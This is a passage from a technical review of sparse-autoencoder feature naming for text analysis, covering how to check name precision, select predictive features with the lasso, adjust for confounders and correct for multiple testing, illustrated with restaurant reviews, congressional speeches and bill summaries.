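Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, warn of an "illusion" of interpretability. A person who looks only at the texts that activate a feature soon sees a pattern, but any sufficiently general property will fit them all, and the person doesn't see the texts that have the property without activating the feature. Names chosen this way have good recall and poor precision. In an example from Bills and colleagues, a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covers every "stop" still gets a high simulation score, because the score depends much more on recall than on precision.

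This argument rests on one example and no measurements. Measuring the precision of an English description requires finding everything in a large body of text that fits it, which Gao and colleagues left for future work. For their own comparisons they used Neuron to Graph, which builds simple token patterns from the activating texts. A program can match these patterns automatically.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to a measurement. Their detector for machine-written text keeps only features with high-scoring names. For a subset of these features, they asked language models to turn each name into a regular expression, a search pattern that can be run on any amount of text, and compared its matches with the feature's activations. About half the names matched almost perfectly, with an F1 above 99.5 out of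 100. The rest were too broad, to varying degrees.

Dugan and colleagues describe the check as informal, and it suits some names much better than others. A regular expression can test for the name "thorough" but not for "academic review feedback or peer review decisions". Literal names are the easiest to get right, so the share of broad names may be higher among the other names. The language model may also have written some of the regular expressions badly. The paper is inconsistent about the names' precision. Its conclusion describes them as having both high recall and high precision, but its limitations section describes low precision as a systematic problem across the field.

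In older work on single neurons, descriptions both included things that didn't activate the neuron and missed things that did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested 300 of the best-scoring descriptions by GPT-4 and found an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. One likely reason for the low recall is that a neuron often fires on several unrelated things while its description mentions only one. SAE features should fire on unrelated things less often.

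The naming procedure also affects whether a wrong name is too narrow or too broad. HypotheSAEs sometimes gives a name that is too narrow, as with Napoleon. No published count shows how often its names are too broad, and this can't be worked out from its F1. One case from the Wikipedia test suggests how easily a reader can miss that a name is too broad. The editors' topic was Atlantic tropical cyclones, and the method returned "is about hurricanes or tropical storms". GPT-4o judged the two to be the same, but annotations from the name agreed with the editors' labels with an F1 of only 0.52. Pacific storms presumably account for part of the gap.

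### When the naming and scoring texts come from one collection

Dugan and colleagues describe how a wrong name can get a perfect score. Suppose a feature fires on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello", and every "Tom" in the collection follows "Hello". The naming model receives many examples of "Tom" and names the feature after the word. The scoring model then uses this name to predict where the feature will fire, and it is right every time. The name omits the requirement that "Hello" come first, but no text in the collection can reveal the error.

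A restaurant firm could run into the same problem. Suppose a feature responds to long waits on busy evenings, and in the firm's customer reviews, everyone who mentions Valentine's Day complains about the wait and hardly anyone else does. The name "Mentions Valentine's Day" would score very well on every measure. But if the firm opened a restaurant in another city, where couples enjoyed Valentine's Day without a long wait, the name would wrongly predict that the feature responds to their reviews.

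Held-out reviews from the same collection can show that a name fits only the twenty reviews GPT-4o read. They can't separate two properties that happen to occur together throughout the collection, because the properties occur together in the held-out reviews too. The regular-expression check has the same limit, as it can only find counterexamples in the texts it searches.

Two properties that occur together in one set of texts may occur separately in texts from another source, or new texts can be written to separate them. Dugan and colleagues suggest creating artificial texts and choosing negative examples that nearly fit the name. To check whether a feature named after Valentine's Day responds to the holiday or to complaints about long waits, the firm would need a happy review of a Valentine's dinner and a complaint about a two-hour wait in October. Ma and colleagues' counterexamples follow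 this plan, with some texts that contain the pattern without the reasoning and others that contain the reasoning without the pattern.

A failure on invented texts doesn't always matter. If every "Tom" in the collection follows "Hello", annotations based on the incomplete name will all be correct. The name becomes harmful when the firm applies it to new reviews or treats it as an explanation of what customers care about. Invented reviews also differ from the ones the SAE learned from, so an unexpected activation may reflect the artificial text rather than the feature.

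### How far scores agree with one another and with people

Good scores should agree with each other, but the evidence that they do is mixed. For the 300 neuron descriptions mentioned above, the correlation between F1 and simulation score was −0.1. All 300 had been among the top scorers, so their simulation scores varied little, which would weaken any correlation. Still, among names with excellent simulation scores, the score doesn't separate the accurate ones from the poor ones. The same paper proves that a name with a precision of 0.50 can have a perfect simulation score with high probability.

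Dugan and colleagues provide some evidence that scoring names is useful. They grouped documents by how strongly a feature activated, asked Gemini to guess each document's group from the feature's name, and scored the name by the correlation between the guesses and the actual groups. Then they had Gemini rewrite documents to remove one named property at a time, and checked whether the detector's output changed as much as the feature's weight in the detector implied. Keeping only features whose names scored above 0.7 improved the agreement in all six configurations, raising the rank correlation by between 0.02 and 0.11, with the largest rise from 0.69 to 0.80. The gain is modest, and it is an average over many features.

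A low score can also come from either a bad name or an unclear feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes testing features without naming them. In one of its methods, intruder detection, a judge sees several texts that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and tries to pick out the odd one. If judges can't, the feature probably doesn't represent a clear concept, and a better namer won't help.

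### DECODE: experts sort the failures

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to let people separate these causes across thousands of features. For each feature, the screen shows twenty activating examples, descriptions by three different language models, and the fuzzing, detection and embedding scores of each description. Phrases on which the three models agree appear as groups, on the reasoning that independent agreement makes a description more credible. The user then assigns the feature to one of five categories:

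| Category | Meaning | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions match the examples | Keep the feature |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending | Write a new name |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Write a new name |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | Discard the feature or retrain the SAE |
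| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Retrain the SAE |

Checking each feature separately does not reveal incoherent splitting. One feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another fired only on "state". Both had faithful descriptions, and the expert noticed the arbitrary boundary between them only after reading their examples side by side.

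Three researchers experienced with SAEs each sorted the 16,384 features of one SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each labelled 138 to 168 items by hand in about two hours, and a classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest. This process classed 45% to 51% of the features as well explained and 43% to 47% as noisy. If these results are right, the SAE caused most of the failures, and rewriting names would not fix them.

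Kim and colleagues then compared the experts with a rule that used only feature similarity and the scores. They judged both against labels for 233 features, which one author had decided after consulting labels and reasons from Claude Opus 4.8. The rule found only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% of them as well explained, while the experts found 67% to 87%. But the experts were too strict with well-explained features, recognising 55% to 75% of them, compared with 84% for the rule.

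There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The rule passed any feature with an average score of at least 0.35, below the 0.5 that random guessing gets on each score, so a higher cut-off might have caught more of the noisy features. The reference also reflects one person's understanding of the categories, formed from the same screens that the experts used.

The experts' advantage was also smaller than these figures suggest. Kim and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the five categories, which gave 0.36 for the rule and 0.37 to 0.41 for the individual experts. Labels the experts assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while those from the classifiers scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Pooling the three experts' work raised the score to 0.62, mainly because more features then had a label from a person. On features that more than one expert had labelled by hand, pairs of experts showed moderate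 to substantial agreement (Cohen's kappa from 0.48 to 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They differed mostly in how much inconsistency they tolerated before calling a feature noisy.

Two of the experts largely ignored the scores, and the third looked at them only to confirm judgements, never changing one because of them. The third expert also read the machine descriptions before the examples, and three times changed a label after finding a pattern that the description had suggested. Kim and colleagues call this anchoring and recommend studying the examples first. The same advice applies to a manager checking the firm's twenty names, because a fluent name makes it easy to see the pattern it describes.

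Scores seem more dependable for comparing naming methods than for approving single names. In He and colleagues' small test, the methods ranked alike by human judgment and by the generation score, but averages can agree even if the score is wrong about many individual features.

### SAEfarer: trying out one's own texts

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present SAEfarer, a tool for understanding text classifiers. As an example, they trained an SAE on the internal activations of a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science. The SAE has 6,144 features, with at most eight active for each token. For each feature, the tool shows snippets of the articles that activate it and a table of predicted against true categories for all such articles. Users can rank the features by how often the classifier is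 wrong when each feature fires.

SAEfarer also lets the user type any text and see whether the feature fires. This tests a name directly, and it can reveal every kind of error if the user thinks of the right text. For a feature that seems to detect sports statistics, the user might enter the same numbers in a company report.

Five PhD students who work on interpretability each tried the tool for half an hour and were then interviewed. They liked the rankings but had two complaints that matter for checking names. The snippets were sometimes too short to show what concept a feature represents, and pasting a snippet into the tool often failed to reproduce its activation, because the activation also depends on the rest of the article. Some also doubted the SAE's quality because they could find no clear meaning for certain features. The pilot did not test whether the tool helps people name features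 more accurately.

The firm could run the same kind of test with altered copies of complete reviews. It has only twenty names to check, and experts using DECODE needed about a minute per feature to read the examples and decide. Even with several altered reviews for each name, one person could check them all in an afternoon.

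## Selecting the features that predict an outcome

The regression picks the firm's twenty features, so it determines which concepts can enter the vocabulary. Checking the names can't correct its choices. Several features may predict the rating about equally well, so the regression could have picked a different list. A feature may also predict the rating only because both depend on something else, such as the type of restaurant.

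### The regression and its penalty

Let y be the column of star ratings and Z the table of activations. The regression gives every feature a weight, and β is the list of M weights. Movva and colleagues choose the weights that minimise

    (1/N) × ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β_M|)

where N is the number of reviews. The first term is the average squared error of the predicted ratings. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds a cost for the absolute size of each weight, and statisticians call a regression with this penalty the lasso. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as a speaker's party, a logistic loss replaces the squared error.

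The penalty adds λ per unit of weight, even when the weight is tiny. If giving a feature a little weight reduces the error by less than it increases the penalty, the feature gets a weight of exactly zero. A penalty on squared weights would add almost nothing near zero, so it would leave nearly all 1,024 features with small nonzero weights.

A large enough λ removes every feature, and a λ near zero keeps almost all of them. To keep exactly H features, Movva and colleagues find λ by binary search, raising it when too many features remain and lowering it when too few do.

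Movva and colleagues set H to 20 for reviews, headlines and speeches. Twenty features kept most of the Yelp dictionary's predictive power, but for the congressional speeches they predicted party worse than all 4,096 features did. Raising H to 100 for the speeches increased the number of names that were significant on new speeches from 15 to 33. The firm can compare the predictive power of its selected features with that of the full dictionary before paying for any names.

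### Why selecting before naming is cheap

Naming all 1,024 Yelp features, with three scored candidates for each, would take about 3,100 calls to GPT-4o and 614,000 judgements by GPT-4o-mini, about fifty times as many as naming twenty features. Naming twenty costs roughly a dollar, so naming them all might cost fifty dollars, which a firm could afford.

The larger saving comes from using activations instead of annotations to measure how well each concept predicts the rating. One pass through the SAE gives all 1,024 activations for a review. If the firm named every feature first and then annotated the training reviews, GPT-4o-mini would have to make 205 million judgements. Methods that annotate every training text are expensive even with few hypotheses. Movva and colleagues estimate that running one such method on all 200,000 reviews would cost over $500 and take 78 hours.

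### Differencing paired headlines

The headline data need an extra step. The website Upworthy tested several headlines for the same article by showing each visitor one of them at random. From each test, Movva and colleagues took the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates, put them in random order as A and B, and set the outcome to 1 if A had won. They trained the SAE on single headlines, then gave the regression the difference in activations:

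    Δz = z(A) − z(B)

Suppose both headlines are about a whale, but only A says that onlookers were shocked. A feature for whales might have activations of 1.1 for A and 1.0 for B, and one for shock 0.9 and 0. Subtracting B's activations from A's gives 0.1 and 0.9, which almost removes the article's subject and keeps the difference in wording. Without the subtraction, the regression could select the whale feature merely because whale articles are popular.

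### The separation score

Movva and colleagues report the strength of each hypothesis as a separation score:

    S = average outcome of texts that fit the name − average outcome of texts that don't

The gap of 2.32 stars for food poisoning is a separation score. Movva and colleagues use its absolute value in their theory. They define the same score for a feature by comparing texts on which it fires with texts on which it doesn't, which lets them bound the difference between a name's score and its feature's score.

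The separation score doesn't depend on how many texts fit the name, but the share of variation that the name explains does. If p is the share of texts that fit, then

    share of variation explained = p × (1 − p) × S² / (variance of the outcome)

By this formula, the food safety name fits roughly ten times as many reviews as the food poisoning name, so it explains more of the variation despite its smaller gap.

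The lasso reduces prediction error over the whole collection, so it favours common features over rare ones with the same separation score. Ranking features by that score would make a rare but serious complaint more likely to be selected. However, this method scores each feature on its own, so all twenty selected features could be versions of the same complaint.

### Correlated features

The lasso usually keeps only one of two very highly correlated features. This example uses three invented features, scaled to have the same variance, with λ/2 = 0.35. The first column of the table gives each feature's covariance with low ratings. The features for rude waiters and for being ignored by staff have a correlation of 0.9, and the feature for cold food is uncorrelated with both.

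| Feature | Covariance with low ratings | Covariance left after "rude waiters" | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| rude waiters | 0.50 | – | 0.15 |
| ignored by staff | 0.48 | 0.48 − 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.345 | 0 |
| cold food | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

A feature gets a weight only if its covariance with the part of the rating that the other features leave unexplained is above λ/2. "Rude waiters" gets a weight of 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15, which brings the covariance for "ignored by staff" just below the threshold. "Cold food" gets a weight, although it is a much weaker predictor on its own.

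If another sample of reviews reversed the order of the first two covariances, the lasso would keep "ignored by staff" and drop "rude waiters", and the predictions would be almost as good. The firm's twenty features are therefore one of several lists that predict about equally well, and a concept missing from the list may still matter to customers. The firm can check how much its list depends on the sample by repeating the regression on random halves of the reviews and counting how often each feature is selected.

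The lasso does not remove every near-duplicate, though. If the correlation in the example were 0.6 instead of 0.9, "ignored by staff" would have a remaining covariance of 0.39 and would be selected. Of the fifteen significant names that Movva and colleagues found for Yelp, six concern staff or service, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management". Feature splitting may explain some of this, because features that each cover part of one complaint activate on different reviews and so need not be correlated.

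### Confounding

A feature can also predict the outcome for a reason unrelated to the research question. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) takes an example from a 2013 analysis by Matt Taddy. Talk of national parks helps to predict a politician's party because public land and the parties are both unevenly distributed across the states. The parks themselves are not a partisan issue.

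The invented numbers below show how this happens. Within each region, Republicans and Democrats mention parks equally often.

| | Western states | Eastern states | All speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that mention parks | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |
| Republican share, speeches that mention parks | 70% | 40% | 67% |
| Republican share, other speeches | 70% | 40% | 52% |
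| Separation score | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

The separation score for all speeches comes entirely from the difference between regions. A researcher who knows this can supply the region as a covariate, another variable recorded for each text. Groups of texts with the same covariate value are called strata. For the firm, a useful covariate might be whether the customer ate in or ordered delivery.

### Selecting within groups

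Xu and colleagues change only the selection step of HypotheSAEs. Their first method, interaction-lasso, adds the covariates to the regression, along with the product of every feature and every covariate:

    prediction = Zβ + Cδ + (Z ⊙ C₁)γ₁ + … + (Z ⊙ C_P)γ_P

C has one column for each of the P covariates, and Z ⊙ C₁ is the activation table with each row multiplied by that text's value on the first covariate. The L1 penalty applies to β, δ and γ together. If the covariate is 1 for western states and 0 for eastern ones, a feature has the weight β in the east and β + γ in the west. The method ranks features by the largest absolute value among their β and γ weights, then names the top H. A feature can therefore be selected even if it predicts the outcome in only one region. The weights δ account for the parties' different strengths in each region, so the parks feature's weights don't need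 to include them.

The second method, demeaned-reweighted-lasso, subtracts the average of each group:

    z̃ = activation − average activation of that feature in the text's group
    ỹ = outcome − average outcome in the text's group
    w = a weight proportional to 1 / (number of texts in the group)

It then runs the lasso on z̃ and ỹ, weighting each text by w so that large groups don't outweigh small ones. In the example, a western Republican's speech has ỹ = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and a western Democrat's has ỹ = −0.7. Mentioning parks no longer predicts the outcome, because the two parties mention them equally often in each region. Differencing the headlines does the same thing, treating each pair as a group of two.

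Subtracting averages works only if a feature's relationship with the outcome has the same direction in every group. Loud music, for example, might go with high ratings in bars but low ratings in quiet restaurants. These opposite effects could cancel in a regression on the combined data, even after subtracting averages, and only the interaction method can find them.

### Tests on bills with known differences

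Xu and colleagues tested the methods on summaries of bills in the US Congress, which they arranged so that they knew the correct hypotheses. Each collection had 2,400 summaries, split equally between groups A and B. The researchers drew three topics from government and the economy and three from social policy, and for each topic put one subtopic in A and another in B. For health, A might contain bills on mental health and B bills on the drug industry. The task was to recover the three social-policy differences with three hypotheses.

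The ratio r set the mix of social-policy and government bills in each group. At r = 0.5, both groups had equal numbers of each. At r = 0.2, group A had 240 social-policy bills and 960 government bills, and group B had the reverse. The covariates were three yes-or-no columns, one for each social-policy topic. A language model annotated held-out bills with each name, and Xu and colleagues computed the F1 score between these annotations and the true subtopics, averaged over ten runs.

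| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 0.35 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming from randomly split bills | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Ranking by separation score | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Plain lasso | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Interaction-lasso | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Demeaned lasso, no reweighting | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Demeaned-reweighted-lasso | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Oracle | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

At the strongest imbalance, plain lasso reached an F1 of 0.23, no better than a language model that named the difference between two random sets of ten bills. The demeaned-reweighted version reached 0.53. The oracle skips selection and shows bills from both sides of each true difference to the naming model, so its F1 of 0.68 is roughly the best any selection method could achieve with the same naming and annotation.

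The comparison is somewhat unfair to plain lasso, because the covariates point to the three target topics while plain lasso gets no information about which differences count. The three features it selected may reflect real differences between the government bills. The test is also less about rare strata than Xu and colleagues suggest, because social-policy bills make up half of the collection at every value of r. Changing r changes how strongly a bill's topic predicts its group. At r = 0.2, government bills are four times as common in A as in B, which makes the topic a confounder, as the region is in the parks example.

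Interaction-lasso probably failed because it had too little data. With 256 features, a size Xu and colleagues tried, three covariates add 768 product columns, and there were only 1,440 training bills. If at most eight features are active for each bill, the average feature is active for at most 45 bills, and for only about seven in any one topic.

In another test, Xu and colleagues assigned five subtopics to A and five to B for bills before 2011, then swapped the assignments for later bills, so that no subtopic distinguished A from B over the whole period. Interaction-lasso had an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.36 for plain lasso, 0.34 for demeaned-reweighted-lasso and 0.79 for the oracle. Choosing between the two methods therefore requires some idea of whether the effects change direction. Xu and colleagues cite a handbook on reviewing medical evidence for the view that such reversals are rare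 in practice.

### Expert ratings of speeches and lessons

Xu and colleagues then compared plain lasso with demeaned-reweighted-lasso on two collections of real texts, with ten hypotheses from each method. For the congressional speeches, the covariate was whether a speech discussed policy or only procedure. The other collection was about 10,000 segments of transcribed mathematics lessons, where the outcome was how well the teacher dealt with pupils' errors and the covariate was how well the teacher managed behaviour.

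The two methods shared eight of ten hypotheses for the speeches and seven of ten for the lessons. Two experts in each field, who didn't know which method had produced which hypothesis, rated how helpful each one was on a scale from 1 to 5. For the hypotheses found by only one method, the averages were:

| | Plain lasso | Demeaned-reweighted-lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Lessons | 2.33 | 3.00 |
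| Both | 2.50 | 3.10 |

The lesson hypotheses changed as expected. Plain lasso returned hypotheses about handing out materials and keeping order, while the new method returned one about teachers asking pupils to explain concepts to each other. But the ratings cover only five hypotheses per method, with two raters each, so the gap between the methods is two rating points in total for the speeches and four for the lessons. One of the new method's lesson hypotheses was about units of weight, a concept that was almost equally common in good and poor segments.

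The covariate also did not remove procedural language from the results. Both lists still included requests for unanimous consent, which were associated with Republican speakers. Republicans held the majority in those years and so managed the schedule. The covariate subtracts the average for procedural speeches, which leaves the differences between the parties within those speeches.

The methods can only adjust for covariates that a researcher thinks of and records. They therefore still have some of the dependence on prior knowledge that SAE features were supposed to avoid, although listing possible confounders is easier than listing all the concepts that might matter.

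### Held-out data and correction for many tests

When a regression picks the best twenty of 1,024 features, some of them look good partly by luck, and testing them on the same reviews would count that luck as evidence. Movva and colleagues instead use held-out annotations to regress the outcome on all twenty names together. They apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a name passes only if its p-value is below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive among the twenty to at most 5%. Fifteen of the twenty names passed in each of the three real collections.

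They also kept related texts on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. No headline appeared in both sets, even though Upworthy used some headlines in several tests, and all excerpts from a speech went into the same set.

Because the regression includes all the names, it measures only what each one adds to the others. "Discusses economic growth or growth rates" passed the significance test for the speeches when included with nineteen other names, but its separation score is just 0.01, and alone it predicts party no better than guessing. The firm should therefore read the separation score alongside the significance test. If it changes H or the names after seeing the results, it needs new held-out reviews for the next test.

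### Testing every feature

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, argues that selecting features by how well they predict an outcome narrows the search, gives the researcher another setting to adjust, and can drop a feature that changes a lot but explains little variation. He tests every feature instead.

The difficulty is the number of tests. Suppose an experiment affects 100 of 10,000 features. At the 5% level, the researcher would find those 100 at best, plus about 495 of the 9,900 unaffected features, so 83% of the findings would be false. Bonferroni prevents this but misses many real effects. Carlson uses a weaker guarantee, called control of the k-familywise error rate:

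    probability of k or more false discoveries ≤ 5%

With k = 1 this is the guarantee that Bonferroni gives. With k = 5, the researcher accepts up to four false discoveries in exchange for more real ones. The procedure, based on work by Romano and Wolf, has these steps:

1. An SAE already trained on a language model's internal activations turns each text into a row of yes-or-no values, one for each feature.
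2. The researcher computes a test statistic for every feature, such as the difference in how often it appears in the treatment and control groups.
3. To see what chance alone would produce, a program multiplies each text's deviations from the average by a random number, recomputes all the statistics, and records the k-th largest. It repeats this many times.
4. The 95th percentile of the recorded values becomes the cut-off, and features above it count as discoveries. If there are at least k, the program can repeat the calculation for the remaining features, which may lower the cut-off.
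5. A language model names the discoveries.

Each random number applies to a whole text, so features that fire together still do so in the simulated data. The cut-off therefore accounts for correlation between features, whereas Bonferroni treats each feature as a separate risk of a false positive.

Carlson applied this to four published experiments:

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Features tested | Discoveries, k = 1 | Discoveries, k = 5 |
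|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Reading a news article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Whether a person read an article before opposing cuts to police funding | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Access to ChatGPT for writing an email | 138 | 5,435 | not given | 128 |

In the first experiment, participants who had read the expert's explanation talked more about demand and spending, as the original researchers had found by hand-coding answers. They also talked more about greed and about Biden taking office, which the hand-coding had missed. There are fewer separate findings than features, though, because some features overlap. In the ChatGPT experiment, three of the features responded to the phrase "I hope this email finds you well".

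The error guarantee holds only in large samples, and 138 participants is not many. The guarantee also covers only the features, not their names. Carlson highlights names that predict with at least 75% accuracy whether a feature fires on held-out texts, but this is a weak standard for rare features. If a feature fires on 10% of texts, a name that fits no texts at all is 90% accurate.

Carlson's approach suits experiments with a few hundred texts, but it would not shorten the list of features for 200,000 reviews. With that many, a correlation of 0.01 between a feature and the ratings would pass a Bonferroni test across 1,024 features, although it explains only 0.01% of the variation. The firm would still need the lasso or something like it to choose twenty.

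### Association and cause

A feature selected from the restaurant reviews is associated with the ratings, but neither the selection nor the testing shows that it causes them. Testing on held-out data checks whether the association is due to chance, and adding covariates controls only for the confounders that the firm has recorded. Carlson's experiments support causal claims, but only about how the treatment affects what people write.

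Of the collections that Movva and colleagues studied, only the Upworthy headlines come from a randomised experiment. Upworthy randomly chose which headline each visitor saw for an article, so apart from chance, differences in clicks between an article's headlines come from the headlines themselves. Headlines that mention being surprised or shocked got more clicks, and those that ask the reader a question got fewer. But Upworthy randomised whole headlines, not single properties. A writer who mentions shock in a new version may also remove a question or name a person, and the regression can separate these changes only if it has features for them. Measuring the effect of shock alone would require testing pairs of headlines that differ in nothing else.

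## What a wrong name does to the finished vocabulary

The firm now has twenty named features that predict its star ratings, and some of the names are probably wrong. The damage depends on the predictor's input. If the predictor uses the activations, a wrong name doesn't change any predictions, but it misleads people who read it. If a language model annotates the reviews using the names and the predictor uses those annotations, a wrong name usually makes the predictions worse.

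### One feature used both ways

For the Yelp billing feature, Movva and colleagues got a good name about billing disputes and a poor one about management trying to deal with a complaint. Suppose a customer gives two stars and writes, "They charged my card twice and nobody ever answered my emails." For simplicity, suppose also that the predictor has only this feature and starts from 3.8 stars. The feature has an activation of 1.5 on the review and a weight of −0.8 stars per unit. In the annotated version, a "yes" for the good name lowers the predicted rating by 1.2 stars.

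| The predictor uses | Good name: billing disputes | Poor name: management tries to help |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3.8 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.6 stars | 2.6 stars |
| Annotations | "yes": 3.8 − 1.2 = 2.6 stars | "no": 3.8 stars |

With activations, the prediction is the same under both names. But the poor name would make the low prediction look like a result of management's efforts, when the customer is complaining that nobody made any. With annotations, GPT-4o-mini correctly answers "no" to the poor name, and the prediction is 1.8 stars too high. The firm can see that error because it knows the real rating.

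Annotations take more computation than activations, since a language model has to make twenty judgements for every new review, while activations need only an embedding and one pass through the SAE. But with annotations, the firm no longer needs the SAE, and an employee could read next month's reviews and apply the twenty names.

### Text classifiers that use names as captions

Dugan and colleagues' detector for machine-written text is a text bottleneck of the caption kind. It runs a document through the language model Gemma 2 2B, applies SAEs at four layers, and takes each feature's maximum activation over the tokens. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then classifies the document from these maxima. The detector explains a decision by listing the features that contributed most, with their names. Shuffling the names would change these explanations but not the classifications.

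Dugan and colleagues protect the reader by dropping features whose names score below 0.7. They note that earlier classifiers built on SAE features, such as reward models and hallucination detectors, kept every feature, including unclear ones. Dropping features can reduce accuracy, though. On a test set that differed from the training texts, it lowered their classifier's F1 from 88.9 to 80.9 out of 100 when they used publicly available SAEs without further training. When they first trained those SAEs further on texts from the detection task, the F1 was 92.2 with and without the poorly named features. This suggests that a vocabulary can have trustworthy names with little loss of accuracy if the SAE suits the collection.

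The remaining captions were still not fully reliable. When Dugan and colleagues had Gemini rewrite texts to remove one named property at a time, the detector's output sometimes moved the wrong way. On academic peer reviews, it moved in the direction that the feature's contribution implied for 89% to 99% of the features with high-scoring names, compared with 60% to 81% on a mixed collection of human and machine text. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement may come from the test, because Gemini's rewriting can add other signs of machine writing.

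In another test, Gemini received the names of all the active features in each machine-written document and was asked to remove the ones typical of AI while changing less than 30% of the tokens. After three rounds, the detectors classified 60% to 100% of the documents as human. A plain request to make the text sound more human achieved at most 8.7%, so the names contain information about the detector. But a name that is too broad would pass this test, because removing everything that fits it also removes the narrower thing that the feature responds to.

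Carlson also names features only after testing them, so his names serve as captions. A wrong name leaves his error guarantee intact but makes the published finding false, because participants did not talk more about the topic it names. Carlson warns that the ready-made descriptions of pretrained SAEs are usually poor on data unlike the SAE's training data, so his method writes new names from the texts in the experiment and scores them on texts it set aside.

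Rao and colleagues, whose image classifiers also run on activations, point out that users can freely choose the list of words used for naming. A user could therefore replace the 20,000 English words with a better list and rename every feature without changing the classifications.

### Text classifiers that use annotations

HypotheSAEs selects features by their activations but makes its final predictions from annotations. NLParam uses annotations earlier, keeping a description of a hidden unit in its network only if annotations made from that description improve the predictions. This rule doesn't check whether the description fits the unit, so a description that has little to do with the unit is kept if it happens to predict the outcome well.

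HypoGeniC has no features, so a hypothesis has nothing to misdescribe and can only fail to predict.

### Proposition 3.1: how far apart the two scores can be

Movva and colleagues select features by how well the activations predict, but they report names. They need some assurance that a good name for a predictive feature will also be predictive. Their Proposition 3.1 provides it under certain conditions. Let Z be 1 if the feature fires on a text and 0 otherwise, let Ẑ be 1 if the text fits the name and 0 otherwise, and let the outcome Y lie between 0 and 1. S is the absolute value of the separation score. Then

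    |S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ

    δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

The fidelity term δ is small when precision and recall are both high. The denominator is the smaller of two shares, the texts that don't fit the name and the texts on which the feature is inactive, so it is close to 1 for rare concepts. Movva and colleagues call the result a triangle inequality, since a name that closely matches the feature can't predict the outcome much worse than the feature does.

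Suppose the firm has 20,000 reviews, and Y is 1 for reviews with one or two stars and 0 for the rest. A feature fires on 5% of the reviews and has a score of 0.30, which means low ratings are 30 percentage points more common where it fires. Its name has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.7.

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Name fits | 700 | 175 |
| Name does not fit | 300 | 18,825 |

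The proof compares the averages that make up the two scores:

1. The average outcome of the 875 reviews that fit the name can differ from the average of the 1,000 on which the feature fires only because of the 175 and the 300, since the two groups share the other 700. Let A be the average outcome of the 700, B that of the 175 and C that of the 300. The difference is (0.8A + 0.2B) − (0.7A + 0.3C) = 0.1A + 0.2B − 0.3C. Because A, B and C lie between 0 and 1, this is at most 0.3 in either direction. In general, the limit is 1 − precision or 1 − recall, whichever is larger.
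2. The same 175 and 300 reviews separate the 19,125 that don't fit the name from the 19,000 on which the feature is silent. These groups are so large that their averages can differ by at most 300 / 19,125 = 0.016. In general, if p is the denominator of δ, this second difference is at most (1 − p)/p times the limit from step 1.
3. Each score is the gap between two averages, so the errors add up to at most 1 + (1 − p)/p = 1/p times the limit from step 1, which is δ.

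Here, δ = 0.3 / 0.95 = 0.316, which is larger than the feature's score of 0.30, so the proposition guarantees nothing about the name.

The worst case is possible but would take an odd coincidence. If the 300 reviews that the name misses were the only ones with low ratings, the feature would have a score of 300 / 1,000 = 0.30, while none of the 875 reviews that fit the name would have a low rating. The errors are more likely to be spread fairly evenly. If low ratings make up 50% of the reviews on which the feature fires and 20% of the others, whether or not the name fits them, then the name's score is 0.24, about a fifth lower than the feature's.

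The proposition guarantees that the name keeps at least half of the feature's score only if precision and recall are both about 0.86 or higher. The stronger the feature, the less accurate its name can be. On a scale from one to five stars, which has a range of four, a δ of 0.316 corresponds to 1.26 stars, so a feature with a gap of 2.3 stars would keep a gap of at least one star with the same name.

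The formula needs precision and recall over the whole collection, which neither the usual F1 test nor a balanced sample measures. In a balanced sample, the earlier feature that fires on 2% of reviews had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.80, which would give a δ of 0.20. In the full collection, its precision was 0.14 and δ is 0.97. Since no score can exceed 1, a bound of 0.97 is almost useless.

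The firm can compute both measures properly from its 10,000 annotated held-out reviews. δ then also covers the annotator's mistakes, because the proof works for any set of yes-or-no answers. δ still covers only one feature at a time, and only the separation score. Movva and colleagues suspect a similar result holds for the share of variation explained, but they haven't proved it.

### The best and worst names for the same features

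Movva and colleagues also tested on the Yelp reviews whether better names give better predictions. They had generated ten candidate names for each of the twenty features, and they built one vocabulary from each feature's name with the best F1 and another from the name with the worst. GPT-4o-mini annotated 10,000 held-out reviews with both vocabularies.

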